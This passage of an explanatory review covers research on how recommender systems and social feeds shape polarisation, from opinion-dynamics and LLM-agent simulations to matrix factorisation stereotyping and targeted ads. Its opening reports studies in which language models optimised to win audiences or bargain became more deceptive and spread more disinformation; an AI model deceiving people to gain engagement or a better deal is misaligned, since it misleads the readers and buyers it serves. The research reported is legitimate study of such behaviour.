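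| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | Misrepresentation | 2.3% → 2.6% |

Disinformation in the campaign statements also rose, from 5.7% to 7.2% for Qwen and from 5.1% to 6.4% for Llama. One statement that had called the candidate a defender of the Constitution became an attack on the "radical progressive left".

The paper's most striking figure, a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, is a rise from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. Some of the errors were small, such as a post that gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article had said at least 78. Llama's posts became more accurate with training, even as they won more readers. The abstract also pairs results from two different models, a 4.9% gain in votes for Llama and a 22.3% increase in disinformation for Qwen.

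The results depend partly on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the personal profiles with simple demographic ones, populism and misrepresentation still increased, but disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average. Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media had risen with the first audience but fell slightly with this one.

El and Zou tested one result on people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. This supports using the simulation to predict what sells. It is weaker evidence about social media, where real readers may know the facts and punish a writer for inventing them. The simulated readers saw only the competing messages, so a fabrication that sounded good carried no penalty.

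Later work found similar behaviour in other competitive settings. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), language-model agents that bid for contracts drifted towards deception without being told to deceive. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) reports that Qwen became deceptive under several training set-ups when trained to bargain for the best price. Neither study involved a feed, and the bidding simulation may not capture the long-term damage that deception does to an agent's reputation. On a real platform, a poster caught lying may lose followers.

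### Testing the idea of a selection environment

Selection could change what gets posted even if nobody learned anything. If a ranking gives angry users more reach, they may gain followers and post more, while other users lose interest and stop. Frimer's results are consistent with some selection, because incivility rose slightly less when the team looked only at changes within each politician's own tweets.

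In Brady's later Bluesky experiment, an engagement-based feed did not significantly change what participants posted. This is weak evidence against Clementson, because the experiment hardly tested whether people learn from rewards. As in a small A/B test, most of the participants' followers kept their usual feeds, so an angry post earned roughly the same reward as before.

A better test would be to change the rewards for everyone and see whether people change what they post. Facebook came close to this when it gradually cut the weight of an angry reaction from five times that of a like to zero by October 2020. A year later, the social media chief of Confederation, a far-right Polish party that does well with emotional posts, told the Washington Post that he had not noticed much of an effect. But that is one party's impression, and Facebook still gave a high weight to comments, which angry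 posts also attract.

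## How opinions separate across a network

People who read one another's posts for years may come to agree, or they may split into separate camps. Researchers can rarely change who hears from whom across a whole platform, so they study this question with simulations. They give each simulated person an opinion, usually a number, and a rule for changing it. They then let the population interact thousands of times, with and without a recommender system.

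If the population in the model splits, the rule and the recommender are enough to produce a split. As with Schelling's model, though, real splits may come about differently. Comparing models still shows which assumptions a prediction depends on.

### Bounded confidence

Under a common rule called bounded confidence, two people influence each other only if their opinions differ by less than a threshold. *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization* (Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2019) starts from a version in which opinions run from 0 to 1 and people meet in random pairs. If their opinions are close enough, both adopt the midpoint. Otherwise, neither opinion changes.

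Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara hold opinions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the threshold is 0.35. Ben is close enough to influence either of the others, but Ana and Cara are too far apart to influence each other. If Ana and Ben meet first, they settle at 0.35. Cara is now 0.45 away from both, so neither can influence her any more. If Ben had met Cara first, Ana would have been isolated instead. With a threshold of 0.5, all three would eventually agree on 0.5, whatever the order of their meetings.

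In a large population whose opinions start out evenly spread, the number of big camps is roughly 1 divided by twice the threshold, rounded down. A threshold of 0.2 therefore produces two camps, and a threshold above about 0.3 produces agreement.

Sîrbu and colleagues then added a recommender that favours pairs with similar opinions. Once it has picked one person, it chooses a partner with a probability that depends on d, the distance between their opinions:

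probability of a meeting ∝ d^(−γ)

The exponent γ (gamma) sets the strength of the bias. If γ is 0, Ana is equally likely to meet Ben, who is 0.3 away, and Cara, who is 0.6 away. She meets Ben 67% of the time if γ is 1 and 80% if γ is 2.

In simulations with 500 people, this bias split populations that would otherwise have agreed. With a threshold of 0.35, extra camps began to appear once γ reached 1.3. With a threshold of 0.2, the number of camps rose from the usual two towards three. The average distance between people's opinions also grew.

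With thresholds above 0.4 the population always agreed in the end, but the bias made this take much longer, because people who already hold similar opinions hardly move when they meet. At a threshold of 0.4, the time needed grew roughly as e^(γ^3.4), so raising γ from 1 to 1.6 made agreement take about fifty times as long. Real populations might never reach agreement. The delay remained even without the threshold, so it doesn't depend on people ignoring distant opinions.

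It depends on the assumption that influence only draws people together. If Ana and Cara instead annoy each other, and every meeting pushes them further apart, a recommender that keeps them from meeting prevents some polarisation. Sîrbu and colleagues acknowledge that in such a model, favouring similar pairs could help people agree. According to the literature review in *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions*, Mäs and Bischofberger compared different influence rules and found that the effect of personalisation depends largely on which one the modeller chooses.

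The starting point also matters. *Mass media impact on opinion evolution in biased digital environments* extended Sîrbu's model and ran it on a real Twitter network of Italians arguing about whether footballers should take the knee at Euro 2020. On this network, the bias towards similar opinions reduced polarisation.

Real networks resemble bounded confidence in that the people each user replies to or follows hold a narrower range of opinions than they would if the links were random. *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks* (Luan, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in replies about American politics on Reddit, replies about COVID-19 on Twitter, and follows among Twitter users interested in topics such as abortion and gun control. The difference was moderate for replies, at about 0.6 standard deviations, and larger for follows.

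But this pattern could arise without anyone influencing anyone, if people follow those who already agree with them. The study recorded who was connected to whom, but not whether opinions changed. A 2026 review, *Consensus or conflict?*, found that research on recommender systems similarly offers more evidence about what people are exposed to than about what they come to think.

### Recommending friends of friends

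Platforms also suggest whom to follow or befriend, often because two users share contacts. These suggestions can divide people by opinion even when the system ignores opinions entirely, according to Santos, Lelkes and Levin's *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks* (2021). Linking people who already share many friends creates tight-knit communities, they explain in their summary for the University of Amsterdam. Each community hears little from the others, so different opinions can survive in each.

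The chance that the system suggests a particular person to a user is roughly proportional to the number of contacts the two share, raised to a power, η (eta). Suppose one stranger shares eight contacts with a user and another shares two. If η is 1, the system is four times as likely to suggest the first stranger. If η is 3, it is 64 times as likely, and the user will rarely meet anyone from outside her circle.

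A later model from the same research group adds similarity of opinion. Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues (2026), in *Combining opinion and structural similarity in link recommendations to counter extreme polarization*, let each simulated person accept one suggestion per round and drop an existing contact at random. Everyone then updates their opinion, which can be positive or negative:

new opinion = 0.99 × old opinion + 0.1 × average influence of contacts

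A contact's influence grows with the strength of their opinion, but only up to a limit, so one fanatic can't sway everyone. Someone with no contacts would slowly drift back to neutral. If recommendations are random, the whole population ends up on the same side, so any lasting division must come from how recommendations are chosen. This makes cause and effect clear within the model, but it also prevents the model from showing how much recommendations add to divisions that have other causes.

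| What the system favours | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Similar opinions, strongly | Two camps of about the same size with no links between them |
| Shared contacts, strongly | One large majority and many small opposing groups |
| Similar opinions strongly, shared contacts weakly | A single network with both opinions, held more moderately |

Similar opinions split the network at a lower strength than shared contacts did and pushed opinions further apart. Surprisingly, combining the two criteria (third row) made the outcome milder, plausibly because a friend of a friend sometimes holds the opposite opinion, so suggesting friends of friends preserves some links across the divide. This benefit appeared only when similarity of opinion had somewhat more weight than shared contacts and the system responded only weakly to the number of shared contacts.

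The two criteria rank differently in a model with a different opinion rule. *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks* (2026) used an adaptive voter model, in which people either copy a contact's opinion or replace the contact. When people could choose replacements only among friends of friends, the population became more polarised than when they could link to anyone who shared their opinion. It also broke into many small pieces, as in the second row of the table.

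Both Dantas Franco's model and the one it builds on may overstate the effect of suggestions. Real users ignore many suggestions and are more likely to drop someone who irritates them than a random contact. There is also some contrary evidence from Twitter. An earlier study cited in *Segregation Before Polarization* (Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, 2026) found that networks built through the platform's "Who to Follow" suggestions were denser but less politically uniform than those built through endorsements by other users.

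### Which divides first, the network or its opinions

Zhao and colleagues studied how a population becomes divided. Their model has 500 people who each follow about 15 others and hold opinions between −1 and 1. In each round, a person sees posts from the accounts she follows and up to ten recommended posts. She moves towards the average opinion in posts within 0.45 of her own and ignores the rest. She may also stop following someone she disagrees with and follow the author of a recommended post she agrees with.

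Whether opinions split before the network does depends mainly on how fast people change their minds compared with how fast they change their contacts. In one pair of runs with random recommendations, people had a 2.5% chance per round of replacing a contact they disagreed with. Opinions split into camps before the network did when people moved 5% of the way towards posts they agreed with each round, but when they moved only 0.5% of the way, they had time to rearrange their contacts before the camps formed.

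When the two speeds were similar, recommending posts with similar opinions made the network more likely to separate first. Recommending people with shared contacts had the same effect, but it was weaker. If real platforms behave like this, a survey could find no change in opinions even though users had already lost touch with the other side.

However, early separation didn't always lead to polarisation. Without reposts, populations that separated first almost always reached agreement in the end, but many stayed divided when reposts were included. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reposts trap groups of people with slowly changing opinions around different positions. Similar-opinion recommendations even helped some populations reach agreement without passing through a highly polarised stage. The paper's abstract says these recommendations ultimately intensify polarisation, which oversimplifies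 those results.

The segregation index measures the share of links that connect people whose opinions are within 0.45 of each other, so it reaches its maximum when everyone agrees. A high segregation score can therefore mean either two isolated camps or a population moving towards consensus.

*Is Polarization an Inevitable Outcome of Similarity-Based Content Recommendations?* (Lee, 2024) uses an even simpler model. Simulated users see the posts nearest to their own position and move towards the middle of those posts. A single cluster of users then splits into several, even though nobody follows anyone and no post has a political meaning. The result depends on users always moving towards what the system shows them, so the model would not fit someone who watches cookery videos every evening without becoming more interested in cooking.

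### Division without a filtering algorithm

Changing a platform's algorithm may not reunite people if they can divide without one. *Online Homogeneity Can Emerge Without Filtering Algorithms or Homophily Preferences* (Törnberg, 2025) adapts Schelling's model to online groups such as forums and chat rooms. In the model, 100 people, each with one of two fixed opinions, start out scattered across 20 groups. One at a time, they interact ten times with members of their group and move to another group at random if too few of those interactions are with people who agree with them.

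People separated almost completely when they wanted just over a tenth of their interactions to be with people who shared their opinion. The change is sudden because a small increase in the share they want can make them much more likely to leave. In an evenly mixed group, the chance that none of ten interactions is with someone who agrees is 1 in 1,024, while the chance of at most one such interaction is 11 in 1,024. Someone who leaves after finding one ally or none is therefore eleven times as likely to go as someone who leaves only after finding none. Each departure leaves the remaining members of the minority more isolated, so they are more likely to leave too.

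Törnberg argues that filtering could prevent this by making people feel less outnumbered. He did not simulate it, but his formula can illustrate it. Suppose a filter raises the share of what a person sees in a mixed group that comes from people who agree with her from 50% to 70%. Her chance of finding no more than one ally in ten falls from about 1 in 93 to about 1 in 7,000. She stays and the group remains mixed, partly because the filter shows her less from the people who disagree with her.

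The paper's title slightly overstates the result, because the simulated people do prefer their own kind, though only very weakly. The groups also have only five members on average, so some will be lopsided by chance. Törnberg himself doubts that the mechanism applies to networks such as X or Facebook. Someone who unfollows an account changes her own feed, but she doesn't leave a group whose other members now feel more outnumbered. The argument fits Reddit or Telegram better.

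Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, simulated a platform more like X. Its 500 users were agents run by a language model, GPT-4o-mini, rather than numbers. Each agent had a persona, a written description of a person based on answers to the American National Election Studies, a large survey of voters. The agents wrote posts about news stories, reposted others and decided whom to follow.

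The users soon divided by party. About 8% of follows crossed between groups, which gave the network a score of −0.84 on a scale from −1 (all follows stay within a group) to 1 (all follows cross between groups). A tenth of the users had at least three-quarters of all followers. More partisan users also attracted slightly more followers and reposts, with correlations of about 0.1.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that these problems can arise without recommendation algorithms or optimisation for engagement. But their basic platform had a simple form of both, since half of each feed consisted of strangers' posts, and frequently reposted ones were more likely to appear. A version that showed strangers' newest posts instead provides better evidence for their conclusion. This change greatly reduced inequality, and the most popular user's following fell from about 203 to 56, but the parties remained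 just as separate and partisan users gained a larger advantage.

The researchers tried five other changes. Showing more posts from the opposing party made little difference, because agents kept engaging with their own side. Hiding follower counts or users' biographies did not bring the parties together either. A bridging algorithm that favoured empathetic and well-reasoned posts worked best, but raised the share of follows between groups to only about 13%.

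In their explanation, reposting builds the network. An agent reposts something it agrees with, its followers see who wrote it, and some of them follow that author. This could well happen among people. But the explanation applies to people only if the agents choose posts for roughly the same reasons people do, and the agents' personas gave them unusually strong reasons to choose by party.

### How much the personas matter

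Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) later tested this in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, using the same simulated platform but removing lines from the personas. A typical persona stated that the agent was a strong Democrat, had voted for Joe Biden, loved Democrats and scientists, and hated Donald Trump and the National Rifle Association. They removed the loves and hates first, then the party, then the vote. They left in the person's general ideology, such as "slightly liberal", and the political problems the person considered most important.

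With the full personas, the network was almost completely segregated. Only about 8% of the connections among Larooij and Törnberg's simulated citizens were between the parties, compared with 21.5% among American legislators in one of the real Twitter networks used for comparison. After the researchers removed these few lines from the personas, links between the parties became nearly as common as in those real networks.

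Removing the lines only from the biographies other agents could see had little effect. The agents had divided mainly because of their own instructions, not because they recognised one another's party. They also gave polarised answers to a questionnaire before they had interacted with anyone, so the platform can't have caused all the division researchers later found on it.

Michailidis and colleagues suggest that the problem begins with the survey, in which even people who seldom think about politics are asked for an opinion on every party and politician. In the persona, each answer becomes an instruction that the language model follows all the time. Adding hobbies and other non-political preferences did not help. Larooij and Törnberg had obtained similar patterns with two other language models, but this doesn't answer the criticism, because changing the model doesn't change the persona's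 instructions.

The experiment shows that a few sentences about party can matter more than any of the six platform changes Larooij and Törnberg tried. It doesn't prove that the shorter personas, which leave those sentences out, are right. No version matched all the real-world comparisons, and a simulation can produce a realistic number of cross-party links for the wrong reasons.

### Equalising the number of posts

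In another simulation with language models, recommendations did increase polarisation. *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) simulated 100 agents, each with an opinion about remote work, from −1 to 1, and about five contacts. Whenever an agent wrote a post, the language model decided how each recipient's opinion changed. In the basic version, only the agent's contacts received the post. In the others, the researchers either added 200 links to the network at the start or showed each post to four extra agents. They chose these links and recipients either by shared contacts alone or by a mixture of network position and similar opinions.

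Polarisation here is the variance of opinions, which is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if the population splits evenly between the two extremes. After 200 rounds, it averaged 0.64 without recommendations and was 0.05 to 0.12 higher with them.

Recommendations also increased the number of posts agents received. To separate the two effects, the researchers stopped each simulation once its agents had received as many posts as those in the basic version, which took 113 rounds on average.

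| Version | Average polarisation with equal numbers of posts |
|---|---|
| No recommendations | 0.64 |
| Extra links, by shared contacts | 0.68 |
| Extra links, by network position and opinion | 0.69 |
| Extra recipients, by shared contacts | 0.68 |
| Extra recipients, by network position and opinion | 0.72 |

The increase was now only 0.04 to 0.08, while results within each version typically varied by about 0.15 from run to run. Part of the original effect therefore came from the number of posts rather than whose posts they were. A real platform that keeps people scrolling longer could have a similar effect, but only if reading more posts makes people more extreme.

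The agents in this simulation tended to become more extreme. When they read a post from the opposite side, they moved further towards their own side in 27% to 40% of cases, depending on the language model. When they read a post from their own side that was milder than their own opinion, they still became more extreme in about a fifth of cases. So for agents like these, more reading can increase polarisation even if the posts come from a varied group of people. The agents also had no memory of earlier posts, so they could not tire of an argument or recall a good reply to it.

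Language models capture some things that a numerical rule leaves out. In a separate test, the researchers compared a post with and without a sentence saying that anyone who disagreed wasn't paying attention. Adding the sentence reduced the share of opposing agents who moved towards the author's view from 53% to 27%. Bounded confidence would treat both versions identically, because they express the same opinion.

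### Agents as substitutes for people

Other simulations with language models have instead produced too much agreement. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, warns that models trained to be helpful and harmless often converge on a consensus when they simulate social media, unlike the users of real platforms. According to *Agent-based Modeling* (2026), Chuang and colleagues found that networks of language-model agents drifted towards agreement unless the researchers gave them a confirmation bias, a tendency to favour information that supports their existing beliefs.

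Agents can therefore agree too readily or divide too sharply, depending on how researchers instruct them. *Agent-based Modeling* also cites a study by Wang and colleagues in which language-model agents tracked observed polarisation more closely than bounded confidence and another classical model did. This result favours the agents, but it is weaker evidence if researchers can produce almost any level of polarisation by rewriting the instructions. The evidence would be stronger if agents with instructions fixed in advance correctly predicted how people responded to a change in their feeds.

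Simulations may still help researchers decide what to test on people. Browser-extension studies are expensive and platforms increasingly restrict access, so *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) uses agents to compare several possible changes before any human trial. The simulation needn't predict the exact size of an effect, as long as it puts the changes in roughly the right order. Researchers can check how stable that order is by repeating the comparison with different personas and language models. If a new ranking algorithm beats a chronological feed only when every agent is set up to hate the other party, its advantage may not carry over to people who use the platform mainly to see their friends' photos.

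## How people are sorted into rigid categories

Most of the simulations in the previous section gave each person a single opinion, but a rigid category is a bundle of traits. Someone who knows how a woman votes may feel able to guess her car, her diet and her view of face masks. Two processes could produce such bundles. A recommender system may treat a user as a certain type because people with similar clicks belong to that type, even if she does not. Beliefs and identities may also line up with party across a whole society, so that more people really do fit the types. Each process can happen without the other, since software can stereotype its users in a country without political parties, and Americans were sorting themselves by party before personalised feeds existed.

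### A user as a list of numbers

Many recommender systems use matrix factorisation, which starts with a table that has a row for each user and a column for each item, such as a film or a post. Most cells are empty, because each person has reacted to only a tiny share of the items. The software gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, called a vector, and adjusts the numbers until they reproduce the known reactions as closely as possible. It then uses the vectors to predict the missing reactions.

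The predicted reaction is the dot product of the two vectors. The system multiplies the first number in one by the first number in the other, does the same for the second numbers and so on, and adds up the results. A user at (0.9, 0.2) and a video at (0.5, 1) give 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.65. The software keeps whatever numbers predict well, so one of them may turn out to track an interest in sport even though nobody decided what it would stand for.

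Collaborative filtering assumes that people who have agreed in the past will agree again. *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems* (Guo, Krauth et al., 2021) points out that this applies to dislikes too. If Alice and Bob both enjoy one item and Alice dislikes another, the system infers that Bob probably dislikes it as well.

### When a user has two tastes that rarely go together

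Suppose most people who watch hunting videos avoid videos of climate protests, and vice versa. The system might place a hunting video at (1, 0), a protest video at (−1, 0), and an unrelated cake recipe at (0, 0). It recommends the two items with the highest scores.

| User's vector | Hunting | Protest | Cake recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
| (−0.8, 0) | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
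| Both (0.8, 0) and (−0.8, 0), using the higher score | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

For a user at (a, b), the two videos score a and −a, and the recipe scores 0. Since a and −a can't both be above zero, no single vector ranks both videos above the recipe, even for a hunter who goes to climate protests and would like both. If the system learns equally from her two interests, it places her near (0, 0), as though she cared about neither. If it has recorded more of her hunting clicks, it ranks the protest video below every neutral item, so she may never see it, even in a long feed. Giving her two vectors, and scoring each item by whichever vector gives it the higher score, solves the problem.

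Guo and colleagues prove that the problem can arise even if every item is some possible user's favourite, unlike the recipe in this example, which can never rank first on its own. If a boxing video at (0, 1) and a ballet video at (0, −1) replace the recipe, each of the four videos ranks first for some possible user, and a user at (0.8, 0.6) gets hunting and boxing. But hunting and protest still can't take the top two places, because one of them always scores zero or less while either boxing or ballet scores zero or more.

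The paper gives an exact test for any set of items, based on the sum of the vectors in each possible pair. A pair can take the top two places only if its sum is a corner of the smallest convex shape that contains all the sums. In this example the shape is a square. Hunting and boxing can take the top two places because their vectors add up to (1, 1), which is a corner, but hunting and protest can't because theirs add up to (0, 0), in the middle. A second theorem shows how to remove this restriction. If every item can rank first alone, then giving each user as many vectors as there are places to fill makes every combination possible.

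Longer vectors could also help. If the hunting and protest videos shared a third number that the recipe lacked, a user vector could use it to pick out both. In simulations with 64 numbers per user, Guo and colleagues could usually construct a vector that suited a given pair. But standard training didn't produce such vectors for the simulated users, even with 128 numbers, although the predicted ratings became more accurate. A system can therefore score better on its measure of success while still failing people with unusual combinations of tastes.

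The researchers measured the failure in two artificial populations, where they knew everyone's true tastes, and in about nine million real film ratings from the website MovieLens. In the second artificial population, a fifth of the users liked a minority topic and a mainstream one equally.

| Measure, with two recommendations per user | One vector per user | True tastes |
|---|---|---|
| First population: share of all possible pairs that somebody received | 35.7% | 53.5% |
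| Minority users: share of recommendations from the minority topic | over 99% | about 45% |
| Minority users: share of pairs that mixed topics | 0% | 30% |
| MovieLens: share of all possible pairs that somebody received | 8.1% | unknown |

The system reduced minority users to the one taste that set them apart, because the majority's dislike of the minority topic had pushed that topic's items far from all the others.

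Guo and colleagues gave every artificial user two tastes, which a single vector was bound to represent poorly, so these figures can't show how many people on a real platform are poorly represented. The MovieLens figure comes from real ratings, but nobody knows how many of the missing pairs anyone wanted. The theorem also applies only to systems that score items with a single dot product. The neural networks that now rank feeds can combine information in more complicated ways, and platforms add rules that favour variety.

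### Behaviour that becomes more alike than tastes

The researchers in these experiments trained each system once, but platforms retrain theirs on clicks that earlier recommendations influenced. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2018) simulates the effect of this feedback loop on 100 users whose tastes never change.

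In each round, every user picked one new item based on her own taste and the item's place in her list. The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender, including matrix factorisation and a simple popularity ranking, with random recommendations and ideal ones based on users' true tastes. They trained each system either once, after 50 rounds, or in every round after the tenth.

To measure how alike people's behaviour became, the researchers paired each user with the user the system considered most similar. They divided the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen. Two people who have each picked ten items, five of them the same, score 5/15, or 33%. People with similar tastes should often choose the same things, so the researchers subtracted the overlap that ideal recommendations would have produced.

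When the recommendation systems were trained only once, users' behaviour became slightly too similar, then returned to the ideal level of similarity. When they were trained repeatedly, every system except the random one made users more alike than their tastes required, and this excess kept growing without making users better off. The users who gained least from the recommendations tended to be those whose behaviour had moved closest to their nearest neighbour's.

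Chaney and colleagues also found that randomly paired users became more alike, so the simulated users grew more similar overall as well as within their own type. They suggest that a dominant majority taste and a narrow echo chamber may both come from a system that relies too heavily on what it has already learned about its users. In a preliminary test, a weighting method meant to correct for earlier recommendations reduced the uniformity and left users better off.

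An item's rank strongly influenced the simulated users' choices. An item in tenth place had to appeal to a user about six times as strongly as the top item before the user would choose it. In the experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues, people were only about twice as likely to click on the top item as on the tenth. Chaney and colleagues report that their findings held with other settings, but the size of the effect on a real platform is uncertain.

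Later work supports parts of this account. In simulations by Carroll and colleagues, showing users random posts kept their preferences more varied than using a recommender did. The sleep-reminder experiment in China suggests that a real system can also miss users' tastes.

### Categories without names

A recommender may sort people into categories that nobody has a word for, whereas an insurer who charges young male drivers more uses a category that its customers recognise. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) takes an example from earlier work on the ethics of these systems, in which a recent purchase of a novelty sweater is more informative about a group of users than their age or gender. The system may reconstruct race or sexuality if it happens to predict clicks, as in the Netflix case, but will otherwise use something else.

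Users can't see these categories, so they guess at them. Brown, a philosopher, examines how this guessing affects people's understanding of themselves. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, noticed that Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters, and that Spotify had offered her a playlist described as "sapphic". She came to realise that she was bisexual. Brown argues that a feed can reveal things about ourselves that we haven't noticed, as friends and relatives often do, because it reflects behaviour we never mention to them.

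The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who defer to algorithms about what is in their minds stop making up their minds for themselves. Brown replies that House used Netflix's recommendations to raise a question, which she then answered herself instead of deferring to Netflix.

The guess may also be wrong, which is a more practical danger. Brown imagines Farah, who considers herself a progressive Muslim but finds her feed full of posts for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative, and she cuts down on contact with her conservative relatives to get away from that part of herself. But the system may have chosen the posts only because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents, in which case she has distanced herself from her family over a trait she never had.

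Brown proposes that platforms explain their recommendations. Telling Farah that "users like you" enjoyed a post would be useless unless the platform also said whether "like you" referred to her behaviour or her address. Good explanations would be hard to write, because a category that exists only as a region in a space of 64 numbers has no name, and any description in words would be approximate and might mislead her again.

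Giving users control over their feeds could also hinder self-discovery. If House had chosen every topic herself, she might never have asked for the playlist that made her think. Brown suggests that platforms could instead tell the user what they have noticed and ask whether the user wants more of it.

### Do people adopt the categories?

House's story is one anecdote, and Farah is invented. The best experimental evidence comes from advertising. In *An Audience of One*, Summers, Smith and Reczek (2016) studied advertisements that companies target at people based on their searches or purchases. Psychologists already knew that labels can change behaviour. In a classic experiment described in The Conversation's *Online ads know who you are but can they change you too*, people who had donated to charity were more likely to donate again if someone had called them charitable. Summers and colleagues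 argued that a targeted advertisement implicitly labels people in a similar way.

In experiments, people who believed an advertiser had picked them for an environmentally friendly product because of their behaviour felt "greener" afterwards, and an advertisement for a sophisticated restaurant made people feel more sophisticated. According to Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself*, those who received the environmental advertisement were also more likely to donate to an environmental cause. Targeting by age or gender had no such effect, presumably because it isn't based on anything the person has done.

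*How Targeted Ads Change the Way We Think About Ourselves*, an article by the marketing software company HubSpot, reports that targeted advertisements can't persuade people that they are outdoorsy if they don't already see themselves that way. But an advertisement accurately aimed at people who dislike the outdoors could make them feel even less outdoorsy. If feeds work in the same way, they would exaggerate traits that people already see in themselves, which could still make a loose category more rigid.

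Unflattering labels may also temporarily change how people see themselves. *Adding Insult to Algorithm* tested advertisements that point to personal shortcomings, such as those for weight-loss products, on 120 people and found some support for this effect.

These experiments are limited evidence for a claim about social media. The effect depends on people recognising that someone has drawn a conclusion about them, and a user who scrolls past hundreds of posts may not think about why each one is there. The experiments also concerned consumer traits and measured reactions soon after an advertisement. They make it plausible that a feed could strengthen an identity over the years, but they don't show that an algorithm has made anyone a more committed Democrat or Republican by treating them as one.

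### How distant contacts line up traits with party

Party categories could also harden without software that assigns people to types. In *How digital media drive affective polarization through partisan sorting* (2022), Petter Törnberg proposes that social media polarise people by connecting them with others outside their local area. He rejects the usual explanation that people grow extreme because they hear only from their own side.

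The University of Amsterdam's *Social media polarize politics for a different reason than you might think* (2022) gives the example of a Republican in Mississippi who may have more in common with a Democrat there than with a Republican in Texas. The two Mississippians vote differently but go to the same church or support the same football team, so a dispute over one issue doesn't set them against each other on everything. Once the Mississippi Republican spends her time with people from all over the country, she starts to think of herself simply as a Republican.

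The model extends one by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who, as Waldrop recounts in a news feature for the journal *PNAS*, treated culture as a list of arbitrary features, such as what kind of hat a person wears. Komuro (2025), in *The impact of digital media-driven affective polarisation on epidemic dynamics*, sets out a version of Törnberg's model step by step, with 1,000 people:

1. Each person has a party, which never changes, and positions on five topics, which start out random.
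2. The software picks one person and draws up a list of possible contacts. A share γ (gamma) of them come from anywhere in the population, and the rest are her neighbours in the network. A higher γ stands for more use of digital media.
3. It calculates her similarity to each of them. A shared position counts 1 and a shared party counts 2, out of a possible 7.
4. It chooses one contact, with a probability proportional to the similarity raised to a power h, which Komuro sets at 32.
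5. She copies one position on which the two of them differ.

In the model, every encounter that changes anything makes two people more alike, and nobody ever moves away from an opponent. Because h is high, a Republican from Mississippi, for example, almost always copies the person on the list who is most similar to her.

| Possible contact | Positions shared | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Democrat next door | 4 | 4/7 |
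| Republican next door | 1 | 3/7 |
| Republican stranger | 2 | 4/7 |
| Democrat stranger | 2 | 2/7 |

If she can choose only between her two neighbours, she is about 10,000 times as likely to copy the Democrat, because (4/3)^32 is roughly 10,000. Positions then pass between the parties, and the area develops its own mixture of them. If she can choose only between the two strangers, each shares about as many positions with her as chance would produce, so party makes the difference, and she is about four billion times as likely to copy the Republican. When Republicans everywhere do the same, their positions become alike, which makes them even more likely to copy one another.

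The measure of polarisation is the average agreement between members of the same party minus the average agreement between members of different parties. Suppose two large towns each contain equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. Everyone in one town holds the same five positions, and everyone in the other holds five different ones. If all the Republicans instead held one town's positions and all the Democrats held the other's, the measure would rise from its minimum to its maximum.

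| What divides the positions | Agreement within parties | Agreement between parties | Polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Party | 100% | 0% | 1 |

In both societies, half of all pairs of people agree, so the amount of disagreement is the same. But in the first, everyone has allies in the other party. Komuro reports that in Törnberg's simulations, more long-distance contact increased polarisation once people's preference for similar others passed a critical level. Komuro's own version, which adds an epidemic, also became more polarised as γ rose.

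The model represents digital media only as a larger share of distant contacts. It doesn't rank posts or maximise engagement, so it would also apply to a chronological feed full of strangers. An engagement-based feed could strengthen the mechanism by adding more posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, or weaken it if those posts came mainly from people nearby.

The result depends on assuming that people choose by similarity and that party matters a good deal. *Attraction by pairwise coherence explains the emergence of ideological sorting* used another model and found that a preference for people with similar opinions was not enough to produce sorting. Sorting appeared only when people also favoured members of their own group whose opinions fitted together politically. Törnberg's model may not need this second preference because everyone in it has a permanent party label. It also leaves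 to chance which position goes with which party, so it cannot explain why opposition to masks became Republican rather than Democratic. Politicians and journalists probably contributed to that.

In an interview with Hendrix (2022), *Model Suggests Digital Media Contributing to “Maelstrom” of Societal Division*, Törnberg warns that Facebook responded to criticism after the 2016 election by trying to create more contact between the parties, which could have intensified the conflict. His model alone doesn't support this. Copying an opponent in the model always brings two people closer, so a platform that made people copy their opponents more often would reduce polarisation. His warning also assumes that online contact between opponents is mostly hostile, which he bases on other research. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* cites one experiment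 in which seeing opposing views on Twitter increased polarisation and another in which two months of news from opposing outlets on Facebook reduced hostility.

### Weak and strong identities

A category can become rigid by lining up with political party, or by coming to matter more to the people in it. Törnberg, Andersson and colleagues (2021) modelled the second process in *Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society*.

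The model places 200 people in a ring and gives each of them one of four fixed identities. The strength of a person's identity can vary from 0.05 to 0.95 and starts at the minimum. Each person interacts with eight others. Some are her nearest neighbours, whatever their identity, and represent contacts at work or in the street. She chooses the rest from everyone in the population who shares her identity, as someone might by joining an online group. More chosen contacts represent better communication technology.

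Every contact gives her feedback equal to her own strength multiplied by the other person's. The feedback is positive if they share an identity and negative if they don't. Her strength then changes by:

change = 0.5 × total feedback × (1 − current strength)

The next table assumes that everyone has a strength of 0.5 and that a quarter of the neighbours share the person's identity.

| Freely chosen contacts | Neighbours | Contacts with the same identity | Total feedback | New strength |
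|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | −1.0 | 0.25 |
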